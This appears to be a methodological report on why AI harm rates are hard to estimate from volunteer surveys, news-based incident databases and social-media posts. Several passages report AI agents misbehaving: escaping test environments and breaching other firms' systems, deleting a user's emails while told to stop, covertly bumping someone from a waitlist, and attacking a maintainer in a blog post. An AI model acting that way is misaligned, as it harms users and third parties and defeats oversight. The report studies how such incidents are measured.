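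The margins of error somewhat understate the uncertainty at the largest sample sizes. A fourfold increase in sample size should halve the margin, but the raked margin fell from ±1.9 to ±0.5, probably because any two subsamples of 8,000 from about 10,000 people share most of their members. This hardly affects the comparison, since bias makes up nearly all of the error.

### People with and without internet access

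The panel benchmarks mix several problems, including who joins, who responds and who answers truthfully. In *Selection Bias in Web Surveys and the Use of Propensity Scores*, Schonlau, van Soest and colleagues (2009) isolated the bias from sampling only people with internet access. They used the 2002 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, a representative survey of older Americans in which about 30% of respondents had internet access. They treated those respondents as the whole sample, adjusted that sample to resemble all respondents, and compared the results with those from the full survey. All respondents had answered the same questions in the same way, so differences in the interview could not explain any gap.

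Before adjustment, estimates from people with internet access differed from the full-sample estimates by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Adjusting for race, sex, education, age, marital status, income, home ownership and self-rated health reduced the average difference to 3.7 points with propensity weighting and 3.4 points with matching. About 40% of the adjusted estimates still differed significantly from the full-sample estimates.

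Adjustment did much less for several of the rarer outcomes, as these six examples from the study show.

| Outcome | Full sample | Internet access, unadjusted | Internet access, propensity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty walking several blocks | 31.2% | 14.9% | 26.7% |
| Heart disease | 25.3% | 16.0% | 22.5% |
| Stroke | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| Difficulty preparing hot meals | 5.1% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
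| Difficulty managing money | 4.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Difficulty using the phone | 2.7% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Weighting closed more than half of the gap for stroke and about 70% for heart disease, but almost none for difficulty using the phone. The error for phone difficulty is small in percentage points, at 2.2, but the weighted estimate is less than a fifth of the true figure. People who struggle with a phone or with money are probably unlikely to be online whatever their age, education or general health, so the few who are online cannot represent the rest.

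Weighting also raised the design effect, the factor by which the variance exceeds that of a simple random sample, from 1.4 to 6.7. But bias made up most of the mean squared error both before and after weighting, and weighting reduced the total error for most outcomes. A real opt-in panel would probably do worse than this test, because joining a panel and answering its questionnaires add further selection.

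### Meng's identity

Why does a larger sample help so little? Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, answers with an identity that holds for any sample, however it came about. Take a population of $N$ people, and let $y$ be the outcome, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $R$ equal 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The average of $R$ over the population is then $f$, the sampled fraction. Writing $E$ for an average over the whole population, the error of the sample mean is

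$$\bar y-\mu=\frac{E(Ry)}{E(R)}-E(y)=\frac{E(Ry)-E(R)E(y)}{f}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,y)}{f}$$

This resembles the covariance formula for reweighting, applied to individuals instead of groups. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that equals 1 with frequency $f$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting these gives

$$\bar y-\mu=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma$$

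where $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome. The identity needs no assumption about how people entered the sample, only that they report the outcome correctly.

Random sampling keeps $\rho$ close to zero, typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size, so it shrinks as the population grows. When people select themselves, nothing makes $\rho$ shrink, so the ratio of a self-selected sample's error to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population size.

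The identity also shows how many random observations a biased sample is worth. A random sample of size $m$, drawn from a large population, has a mean squared error of about $\sigma^2/m$. Setting this equal to the squared error above and solving for $m$ gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Meng used a large online survey from before the 2016 American election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, is about as accurate as a simple random sample of 404 people (0.01/0.99 × 1/0.005² ≈ 404).

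When a harm is rare, even a tiny correlation between harm and replying can produce a large relative error in the estimated harm rate. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations, one in a thousand of them harmful, and the company asks for feedback after each. Users reply after 1% of harmless conversations and 2% of harmful ones. The company receives about a million replies, and 0.2% of them report harm, which is twice the true rate. The correlation between harm and replying is only 0.003, but the million replies estimate the harm rate about as accurately as a random sample of 1,000 conversations would. If use grew tenfold and reply rates stayed the same, the estimate from ten million replies would be about as accurate as the one from a million.

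In the weighted version of the identity, inclusion multiplied by weight replaces $R$ in the correlation, and $1-f$ becomes $1-f+CV^2$, where $CV$ is the coefficient of variation of the weights. When the sample is a small part of the population, the second change multiplies the error by about the square root of Kish's factor. In the chatbot survey with 80% of replies from work, Kish's factor was 1.56 and its square root is about 1.25, so weighting reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by more than a fifth.

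Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination had the same problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that by May 2021, an online survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week through Facebook overestimated first-dose uptake among American adults by 17 percentage points. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 0.25, so an error that large is typical of a random sample of nine people or fewer.

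### Adding a convenience sample to a random one

A biased sample might still be useful alongside a random one. Elliott and Haviland (2007), in *Use of a web-based convenience sample to supplement a probability sample*, studied a weighted average of the two estimates. Suppose the random sample gives an unbiased estimate with variance $V_1$, and the convenience sample gives an independent estimate with bias $B$ and variance $V_2$. The best weighted average gives each estimate a weight inversely proportional to its mean squared error, and the result satisfies

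$$\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}=\frac{1}{V_1}+\frac{1}{B^2+V_2}$$

Now let the samples have $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, and write the bias as $b$ standard deviations of the outcome, so that $V_1=\sigma^2/n_1$, $V_2=\sigma^2/n_2$ and $B=b\sigma$. Multiplying through by $\sigma^2$ turns precision into a number of random observations:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\text{MSE}}=n_1+\frac{1}{b^2+1/n_2}\;<\;n_1+\frac{1}{b^2}$$

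However many people join the convenience sample, it adds the equivalent of fewer than $1/b^2$ random observations, where $b$ is its bias in standard deviations. This limit is Meng's effective sample size, because his identity gives $b = \rho\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. A bias of 0.1 standard deviations caps the contribution at 100. The best raking in the 2016 panels left 6.3 points of bias, which is 0.126 standard deviations for an outcome near 50% and caps the contribution at 63.

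Elliott and Haviland conclude that the combination is practical only under three conditions:

- The bias left after adjustment must be no more than about 0.1 standard deviations, which is five points for an outcome with a prevalence of 50% and three points at 10%.
- The random sample must have at least 1,000 to 10,000 members, so that the analyst can estimate the bias adequately.
- Thousands of convenience interviews, and probably tens of thousands, must be cheap to collect.

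The first two conditions allow only a small gain. With 1,000 random interviews, a convenience sample with a bias at the limit of 0.1 standard deviations adds at most 10% to the effective sample size, and with 10,000 it adds at most 1%. A much smaller bias would allow a larger gain, but only if the analyst knew the bias was small. With 1,000 random interviews, the standard error of the estimated bias is at least 0.03 standard deviations, so the analyst could not reliably distinguish a bias of 0.01, which would add as many as 10,000 observations, from one of 0.04, which would add about 600.

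### The limit applied to a rare harm

The 0.1 limit is far too loose for rare outcomes. If a harm occurs in 0.15% of conversations, its standard deviation is √(0.0015 × 0.9985), or 3.87 percentage points. The limit therefore allows a bias of about 0.39 points, more than twice the true rate. An estimate of 0.54% from a convenience sample could still meet the limit.

A procedure that always returned zero would also pass. Its bias would be 0.15 points, or 0.039 standard deviations, so by the $1/b^2$ rule it would be as accurate as a random sample of about 666 conversations. This equivalence has some basis, because a random sample of that size would contain one harmful conversation on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. For rare harms, an estimate can therefore have a small error in standard deviations and still carry almost no information about the rate.

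Keeping the bias within a tenth of the true rate would require a limit of 0.0039 standard deviations, about 26 times stricter. To check that limit, the company would need about 67,000 randomly chosen conversations just to bring the standard error of the estimated bias down to 0.0039. A random audit of that size would by itself estimate the harm rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value, so the company would no longer need the convenience sample for the overall rate.

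### False answers

The analysis so far assumes that people answer truthfully. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* re-examines six American surveys from 2021, each with about 5,000 respondents. Three used opt-in panels, and three used panels that recruited members at random by post. After weighting, the opt-in surveys' estimates on 12 yes-or-no questions differed from the benchmarks by an average of 6.1 to 8.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 to 3.9 for the randomly recruited panels.

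Much of the error came from people who seem to answer "yes" whatever the question. In an earlier analysis of the same surveys, Kennedy and colleagues found that large shares of young and Hispanic respondents said they received at least three of four government benefits, such as food stamps and workers' compensation. The figure was between 6% and 11% in the opt-in surveys, against a true rate of 0.1%. In one opt-in survey, the average error was 15 points for people aged 18 to 29 and 3.4 points for those aged 65 and over.

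*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* compares propensity weights with the original weights. The average error was slightly higher with propensity weights in all three opt-in surveys, rising in one, for example, from 8.7 to 9.1 points. Weighting can also increase the error from false answers if the people who give them belong to groups underrepresented in the panel, because it makes their answers count for more.

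For a rare harm, false reports can far outnumber true ones. If 0.15% of users experienced the harm and 2% of the others say they did, the survey will show a rate of about 2.1%, and 93% of the positive answers will be false. The bias is then about half a standard deviation, so by the $1/b^2$ rule even a million such answers estimate the rate only about as well as four random, accurate observations. A company that asked users about harm could reduce this bias by checking the conversations behind the positive answers.

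An analyst who can estimate the bias from other surveys can subtract it. The same paper does this by estimating the bias for each question and age group from four of the six surveys, correcting the fifth, an opt-in survey, and combining it with the sixth, a random panel. With all 4,912 members of the random panel, this reduced the average error from 2.4 to 2.3 points. With only 100 of them, it reduced the error from 8.1 to 4.7 points. The $1/b^2$ cap does not apply here because the analyst removes the bias before combining the samples. But the method works only if the bias is similar across surveys, which is more plausible for similar panels answering the same questions in the same month than for users of different AI products.

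### Doubly robust estimates

Newer methods protect against some modelling mistakes by using two models at once. Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data*, review and extend a family of them. One model predicts each person's outcome from characteristics $x$, such as age and education. The other predicts the chance that such a person joins the convenience sample. If $A$ is the random sample, $B$ the convenience sample, $\hat m(x)$ the predicted outcome and $\pi$ the chance of inclusion, the basic estimate is

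$$\hat y_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in A}\frac{\hat m(x_i)}{\pi^A_i}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in B}\frac{y_i-\hat m(x_i)}{\hat\pi^B_i}$$

The first sum estimates the average outcome for the whole population from the outcome model's predictions, using the random sample for the mix of characteristics. The second corrects that estimate using the model's weighted errors in the convenience sample, much as the GREG correction did for the flu survey. If the outcome model is right, those errors average to zero whatever the weights. If the inclusion model is right, the weighted errors offset any error in the outcome model's predictions. The estimate therefore approaches the true value in large samples if either model is correct.

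Both models still rely on post-stratification's assumptions that, among people with the same characteristics, joining the convenience sample is unrelated to the outcome and everyone has some chance of joining. If harm prompts people to reply, both models fail. In the chatbot survey where harmed users replied more readily, an outcome model would reproduce the inflated rates of 3% at work and 7% at home. Its errors on the survey responses would average to zero, so the doubly robust estimate would be 5%, no better than the post-stratified one.

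When the random sample also records the outcome, Seaman and colleagues combine this estimate with one from the random sample alone, and they discuss first testing whether the two agree. Such a test can reveal a serious bias when the outcome is common, but it is less reliable when the outcome is rare. If a harm had a rate of 0.15%, a random sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about seven or eight cases. If a very large volunteer survey put the rate at 0.25%, two thirds too high, the test would miss the discrepancy about half the time.

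## News-based incident databases checked against mandatory crash reports

Unlike the volunteer surveys, news-based databases of AI incidents contain only harms and near misses. For nearly every kind of AI harm, there is no official count to check them against. Self-driving car crashes in California are an exception, because state law requires companies to report them. Abraham and colleagues used those reports to check the AI Incident Database (AIID) and found that the two sources agreed about when the danger was growing only slightly more often than expected by chance.

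### How news becomes a record

In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) traces the AI Incident Database (AIID) to a 2018 spreadsheet. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant assembled the initial collection by searching Google for known AI failures and reading promising results from the first three pages. Anyone can now submit an article, and human editors decide whether to accept it.

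A few people submit many of the reports in the AIID. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. They found that a handful of submitters had sent in hundreds of reports, while most had sent in only one. The most active submitters were current or former AIID editors.

In the AIID, a report is a source document, such as a news article or court filing, and an incident is the editors' short account of an event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to file later articles, lawsuits and regulators' findings about the same event under the existing incident. Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 reports per incident, so a sensational event can attract dozens of reports and still count as one incident.

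The AI Incident Database had 6,173 reports by May 2026. It had 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and the newest entry on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page in September 2026 was Incident 1697. The number of separate incidents may be slightly lower than 1,697 because editors merge duplicates and retire their numbers.

The OECD runs a much larger collection that does not rely on submissions. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the collection worked in 2025. The news-monitoring service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. One language model filters out groups that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. A third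 model writes the title, summary and labels, and checks whether the event is already in the collection. The OECD gives the daily number of incidents and hazards as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AIID. That total is not a count of harms, because it includes hazards. These made up eight of the 17 entries at the top of the list, including a call for regulation by the UN's human rights chief and a television interview in which Anthropic's chief executive warned about future AI.

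Automated classifiers also label the AIID's records. In MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model rates the severity of 13 kinds of harm in each incident, from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT, the model agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Such labels help analysts group records, but they cannot add events that nobody reported.

### The steps from harm to record

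A patient in Australia agreed to let an AI system transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The software falsely wrote in her medical record that she had used psychedelic mushrooms. By September 2026 the case was in the AIID as Incident 1695, but it could have failed to reach the database at any of six steps.

An error can be reported only if somebody notices it, and a patient who never reads her notes does not learn what the software invented in them. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe harms, possibly from recommendation algorithms, that are spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual may be able to observe them.

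The patient also had to connect the error with AI. That was easy for her because the clinic had asked for her consent, but a job applicant whom software ranks last may never know that software was involved.

A harm must become public before a news-based database can record it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Several jurisdictions already require incident reports, but the public learned of recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, California officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

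A journalist had to find the story worth publishing. Australia's public broadcaster covered the mushroom case, but journalists probably wouldn't cover the thousandth error of this kind. In countries with few reporters or little press freedom, even the first such error might go unpublished.

Someone had to find and submit each article in the AIID. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to miss harms inside private organisations. They rank first-hand posts on social media, such as X, last in their order of preferred sources.

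Finally, the editors had to accept the case. They look for a specific event that probably would not have happened in the same way without AI, and for harm beyond ordinary inconvenience. Wrong chatbot answers that nobody relies on usually fail this test, as do routine outages and faulty legal drafts that a lawyer corrects before filing. Studies that report a pattern without identifying individual events, such as a survey of how often medical software invents facts, do not count as incidents either.

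The probability that a harm is reported is the product of the chances of passing each step. With six steps and a 50% chance at each, 1.6% of harms become records. If the chance in another country is 40% at each step, 0.4% do. Two countries with the same harm rate would then have recorded rates that differ almost fourfold.

### The AIID and California's crash reports

Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report each collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the AIID's records on autonomous vehicles, which contained 75 incidents and 565 reports from July 2014 to February 2025. In the period both sources cover, the AIID lists at most 4 incidents a month, while the California reports list up to 22 collisions a month.

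The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, separately for each source: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. They chose the phase based on how far the month's level was from that source's average and whether the series was rising or falling. If AIID records followed actual crashes closely, the two sources should usually be in the same phase.

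They were in the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur even between unrelated series, so Abraham and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance. To find $p_e$, one multiplies the shares of months that the two sources place in a given phase, then adds up the products for all six phases. This gives 9.7%, so

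$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097}\approx 0.062$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Nearly two thirds of the mismatches have a simple cause. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months in the calculation, which put those months in the first phase. California had at least one collision every month and so was never in that phase. Kappa could therefore not have exceeded about 0.40 even if every other month had matched. The remaining 39 months produced 13 matches, compared with about 8 expected by chance. (The paper dates the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, so either the dates or the count of 85 must be wrong.)

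The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for publication delays raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant.

Sparse data partly explain the weak correlation. If California averaged ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the AIID recorded a random 7% of them, the two monthly counts would correlate at only about 0.40. The standard error of a correlation over 85 months is about 0.1, so the observed 0.123 is still lower than one would expect from sparse data alone.

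The sources also cover different vehicles and places. The AIID series includes Tesla crashes, in which a human was supposed to be supervising the car, and some events outside California. The two series would therefore differ somewhat even if journalists covered every crash.

The comparison shows that raw AIID counts are a poor guide to California's collisions, but it does not isolate the effect of newsworthiness. Matching individual California collisions to AIID records would do that better. The share with a record would be the AIID's reporting probability for those collisions, and an analyst could calculate it separately for minor and serious crashes.

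Abraham and colleagues also used California's mileage data from December 2020 to November 2024 to calculate the rate of AIID incidents per million miles. The number of incidents was flat while mileage grew, and the rate fell by an estimated 0.023 per month. They took this as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, accounts for the number of incidents. But the p-value was 0.27, so a trend this large could easily arise by chance if the rate were constant.

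### What expert reading recovered

Abraham and colleagues then read the AIID reports to see what people who knew the industry could infer without California's data. They set aside the Tesla cases, concentrated on California and identified three turning points:

- In February 2016, the first incident involving a Waymo car showed that autonomous vehicles had arrived on the state's roads.
- In June 2022, an incident showed that a rival company, Cruise, had begun operating there.
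- In October 2023, Cruise left the market after another incident.

An algorithm that looks for abrupt changes had found five in California's collision counts but only two of them in the AIID counts. The expert readers identified the beginning and end of the period of greatest risk, which the algorithm had missed in the AIID data. Their dates are approximate, since the nearest changes in California's counts are in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before the events the readers chose.

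The readers were the study's authors and already knew the industry's history, so the test was not blind. They also assumed that companies seldom make their cars less safe, so that changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in mileage. That assumption helps date the growth of self-driving services, but it rules out a rise in the harm rate, which is what a regulator would most want to detect. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in deployment and not in underlying risk.

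### Testing the assumptions of post-stratification

Incident databases leave out the harmless occasions that post-stratification needs, but an analyst might try to supply the missing denominators from another source. Let $r_h$ be the number of records in group $h$, $N_h$ the group's exposure and $N$ the total exposure. Weighting each group's rate of records by its share of exposure gives

$$\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\times\frac{r_h}{N_h}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_h r_h$$

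The group exposures cancel, leaving total records divided by total exposure, which is the same estimate the analyst would get without post-stratification. To correct for uneven reporting, the analyst would have to divide each group's records by that group's reporting probability, which nobody appears to have measured for these databases.

Even total exposure is seldom available. As a proxy for exposure to deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the stars (bookmarks) that eight software projects had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. The OECD compares incidents with all AI news. On its monitor's front page, it describes incidents as a falling share of that news, while *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference talk about the monitor, calls the share stable. The share depends on what else journalists write about AI. If AI companies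 launch twice as many products and the press covers every launch, the share falls even if AI harms as many people as before.

A country's share of the records can also depend on one editor's searches. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them, about 10%, concern Kosovo, which has about 0.02% of the world's population. Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases after seeing reports of manipulated videos around the country's election. Weighting countries by population would multiply Kosovo's records by about 0.002, but it could not add records for countries whose press nobody had searched.

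Post-stratification assumes that incidents within a group are equally likely to be reported. News coverage violates this assumption almost by definition, because journalists choose events for their severity, novelty or famous participants. Finer groups do not solve the problem, because a fatal crash is more likely to make the news than a scraped bumper in every country, year and type of vehicle.

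Relying on a few submitters and publishers also makes estimates less precise, because their records are not independent of one another. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, somebody suffered actual harm in 81 (24%) of the 336 records where a generative AI system itself took the action. The 95% interval would be 20–29% if the records were independent, but it widened to 15–38% when the compilers resampled whole websites, which keeps records from the same site together. The second interval is two and a half times as wide, so the 336 records are about as informative as 50 independent ones. Removing the ten largest websites raised the share of records with actual harm to 40%.

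### Several records of one event, and one record of thousands

A harm rate needs a consistent unit, which these databases lack. In the OECD monitor, articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. Two of its entries dated 12 September 2026 both describe the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI calling for slower AI development. The AIID's editors may record both a coordinated campaign and an individual event within it if readers would find it useful to look them up separately.

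A single record can also cover many harms. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 people whom the messaging service Discord reportedly banned by mistake because its automated moderation system flagged harmless images. Incident 1546 concerns a Google earthquake alert system that reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in 2023. Each counts as one incident, as does a delivery robot's collision with a bus shelter in Chicago. If an analyst counted people affected instead of incidents, the earthquake record would probably account for more than all the other records from those three months combined.

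Paeth and colleagues call one form of this problem multiplicity. A language model with millions of users can make even a rare mistake thousands of times. They also discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as one per family. Weighting by group cannot settle such choices, because the number of harms per record varies widely within any group.

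### Capture–recapture

The overlap between two databases that each miss many incidents may indicate how many incidents neither has found. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose database A has 200 incidents, database B has 150, and 30 appear in both. A fifth of B's incidents are also in A. If B's incidents are a fair test of A's coverage, then A contains about a fifth of all incidents, and the total is about 1,000. Writing $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the sizes of the lists and $m$ for the overlap,

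$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{200\times150}{30}=1{,}000$$

The two databases together contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Databases that draw on the same news violate this assumption. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 200 are newsworthy, and each database independently records 60% of the newsworthy ones and 2.5% of the rest. Each database will have about 140 incidents, and the two will share an average of 72.5, nearly all of them newsworthy. The estimated total is then 140 × 140 / 72.5, or about 270, little more than a quarter of the true number.

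More generally, if each incident has the same chance of entering either database but some incidents have better chances than others, the estimate centres on roughly

$$\hat N\approx\frac{N}{1+CV^2}$$

where $CV$ is the coefficient of variation of those chances. The denominator has the same form as Kish's factor for unequal weights, and in this example it equals 3.7. Incidents that never reach the press have no chance of entering either database, so the overlap carries no information about them.

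The estimate is even worse when one list copies another. MIT's tracker relabels the AIID's own records, so the two would overlap completely, and the formula would give the size of the AIID as the total number of incidents in the world. *The Agent Incident Registry* searched 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates out of 602 candidates, but it does not estimate how many incidents it missed, because its sources overlapped and were not a random sample.

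Matching errors push the estimate in the other direction. If the analyst overlooks 10 of the 30 shared incidents in the first example, the estimated total rises from 1,000 to 1,500. This is a real risk with the OECD monitor, where late articles can cause one event to be recorded as two. A second list would be more useful if it did not depend on the press, as with mandatory reports, insurance claims or a random audit.

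### Prevalence within a database

Researchers disagree about what they can infer from these records. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children to establish the "nature and prevalence" of AI harms to them. The most common harms concerned children's dignity, the way others depicted them, and their psychological health. Misuse, poor governance and unsuitable deployment accompanied these harms more often than defects in the AI models did. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge reporting bias and state that all their figures are counts of incidents, but "prevalence" ordinarily means how common something is in a population.

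The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of the incidents, or 86%, so the results mostly describe what language models selected from the news. If $D_k$ is the number of harms of type $k$ and $\pi_k$ their reporting probability, that type's expected share of the records is about

$$\frac{D_k\,\pi_k}{\sum_j D_j\,\pi_j}$$

If two harms are equally common but one is ten times as likely to be reported, the more reported harm makes up 91% of the records. Fake nude images of schoolgirls can lead to police investigations and headlines, while a tutoring program that teaches a child something false probably won't. Reporting may also affect the finding about causes, because journalists can often establish that someone misused an image generator but can seldom find out why a model failed.

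*The Agent Incident Registry* declines to infer rates. It found actual harm in 184 of its 487 records, or 38%, but attributes this share mainly to the mix of sources. Researchers' demonstrations and disclosures of weaknesses account for 285 records and only 5 harms, while attacks and accidents in real use account for the other 202 records and 179 harms. If the registry had contained twice as many records from researchers, with the same proportion of harms among them, the overall share would have been 24% without any change in the safety of AI agents.

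*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, is also cautious, interpreting changes across 14 themes as changes in media coverage. Counts of self-harm linked to chatbots need the same care because, as Mengesha and colleagues put it, they too combine reporting, exposure and harm. Journalists do not always distinguish reporting from harm. After a 2026 AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues point out that the "study" was an informal blog post.

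### Learning and early warning

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) do not claim to measure harm rates. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. The AIID's founders modeled it on records of transport accidents and computer failures, and Paeth and colleagues describe its goal as making similar incidents less likely. One well-documented case can be enough for that. An engineer who reads that a delivery robot failed to detect the glass in a bus shelter can test other robots on glass, however rare such crashes are.

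News stories often lack the technical detail engineers need, a criticism Richards and colleagues accept. They found that developers or deployers had responded officially to only 5.8% of the incidents added since the AIID began tracking responses in 2023. They consider the database more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react after something goes wrong.

Early warning requires far less complete reporting than estimating a rate does. If each harm independently has a 1% chance of being recorded, the chance of at least one record after $n$ harms is $1-0.99^n$, which reaches 95% at about 300 harms. On average, 300 harms would produce three records. An analyst who saw three records would know that the harm existed, but could only narrow the number of cases to between about 60 and 900, even if the 1% figure were certain.

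Abraham and colleagues' analysis of deepfakes suggests that adjusted data could sometimes give earlier warning than raw counts. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, they found a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before recorded incidents surged. But they identified the rise in hindsight and had no independent data to confirm it. For harms that victims never notice or companies keep to themselves, the probability of a report may be so close to zero that the data give no warning.

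## AI misbehaviour posted on X: counts without a population

Users who catch an AI system misbehaving sometimes post a screenshot, and many of these cases never reach the news. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searches for such posts on X (formerly Twitter). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes one case in which an Australian gym member's AI agent, apparently without the member's knowledge, removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place.

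In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the observatory's method and its first five months of data. They look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what users or developers intend. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which is covert or misaligned but not necessarily both, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction or hiding what it has done.

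### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The collection covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | – |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts with credible evidence | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

To match the search, a post had to mention AI, use either a word linked to scheming or an expression of alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. The researchers used more than 1,000 keywords, most of them variants of 175 base terms. These range from jargon such as "reward hacking" to everyday words such as "lie" and "delete". The expressions of alarm include "wtf", "skynet" and a skull emoji.

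These keywords determine which incidents the observatory can find. The search misses screenshots whose captions contain none of them, and posts that describe the problem in text alone. The listed terms are all in English, so a complaint in Japanese would match only through a borrowed word or an emoji. Because every post must contain a possible sign of trouble, the search also leaves out most harmless use of AI.

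A cheap language model then discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looked more like misalignment or concealment than an ordinary error. Under its prompt, the model had to choose the lower score when in doubt. Behaviour in experiments did not count.

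The total depends heavily on the cutoff score of 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, and a cutoff of 6 would have left only 182. In the highest-scoring incident, rated 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code.

To merge posts about the same event, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then combined groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, provided the texts were at least slightly alike. In one event, which accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user was telling it to stop.

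Merging can distort the trend as well as the total. When many people suffer the same failure with the same product, the rule may merge their separate cases into one, and this is more likely in a busy month. The researchers split one such group, six posts about Claude deleting data, into six incidents, but they inspected only groups of three or more posts. They also counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although two describe the same deleted database and two others describe the same wiped codebase. The press had covered the database deletion in July 2025, before the study period began. The series therefore shows when people posted, which can be months after the event.

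### The check on 52 posts

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and nine language models rated the same posts three times each. The researchers measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between their consensus and Claude Opus 4.6. This was the highest result of the nine models, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to score the whole collection. The 0.77 is probably a little too high, because they chose the model and measured its performance on the same 52 posts.

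The test is too small to show how many of the 895 credible posts are false positives. The researchers selected the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, but fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly passed one screened post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 would be false. Even if the model correctly rejected 52 out of 52 irrelevant posts, its error rate could still be above 5%. The experts also judged the same screenshots as the model, so their agreement is not evidence that the screenshots were genuine.

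### Three factors behind a 4.9-fold rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first 32 days of the study with the last 32.

| Series | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Screened posts | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

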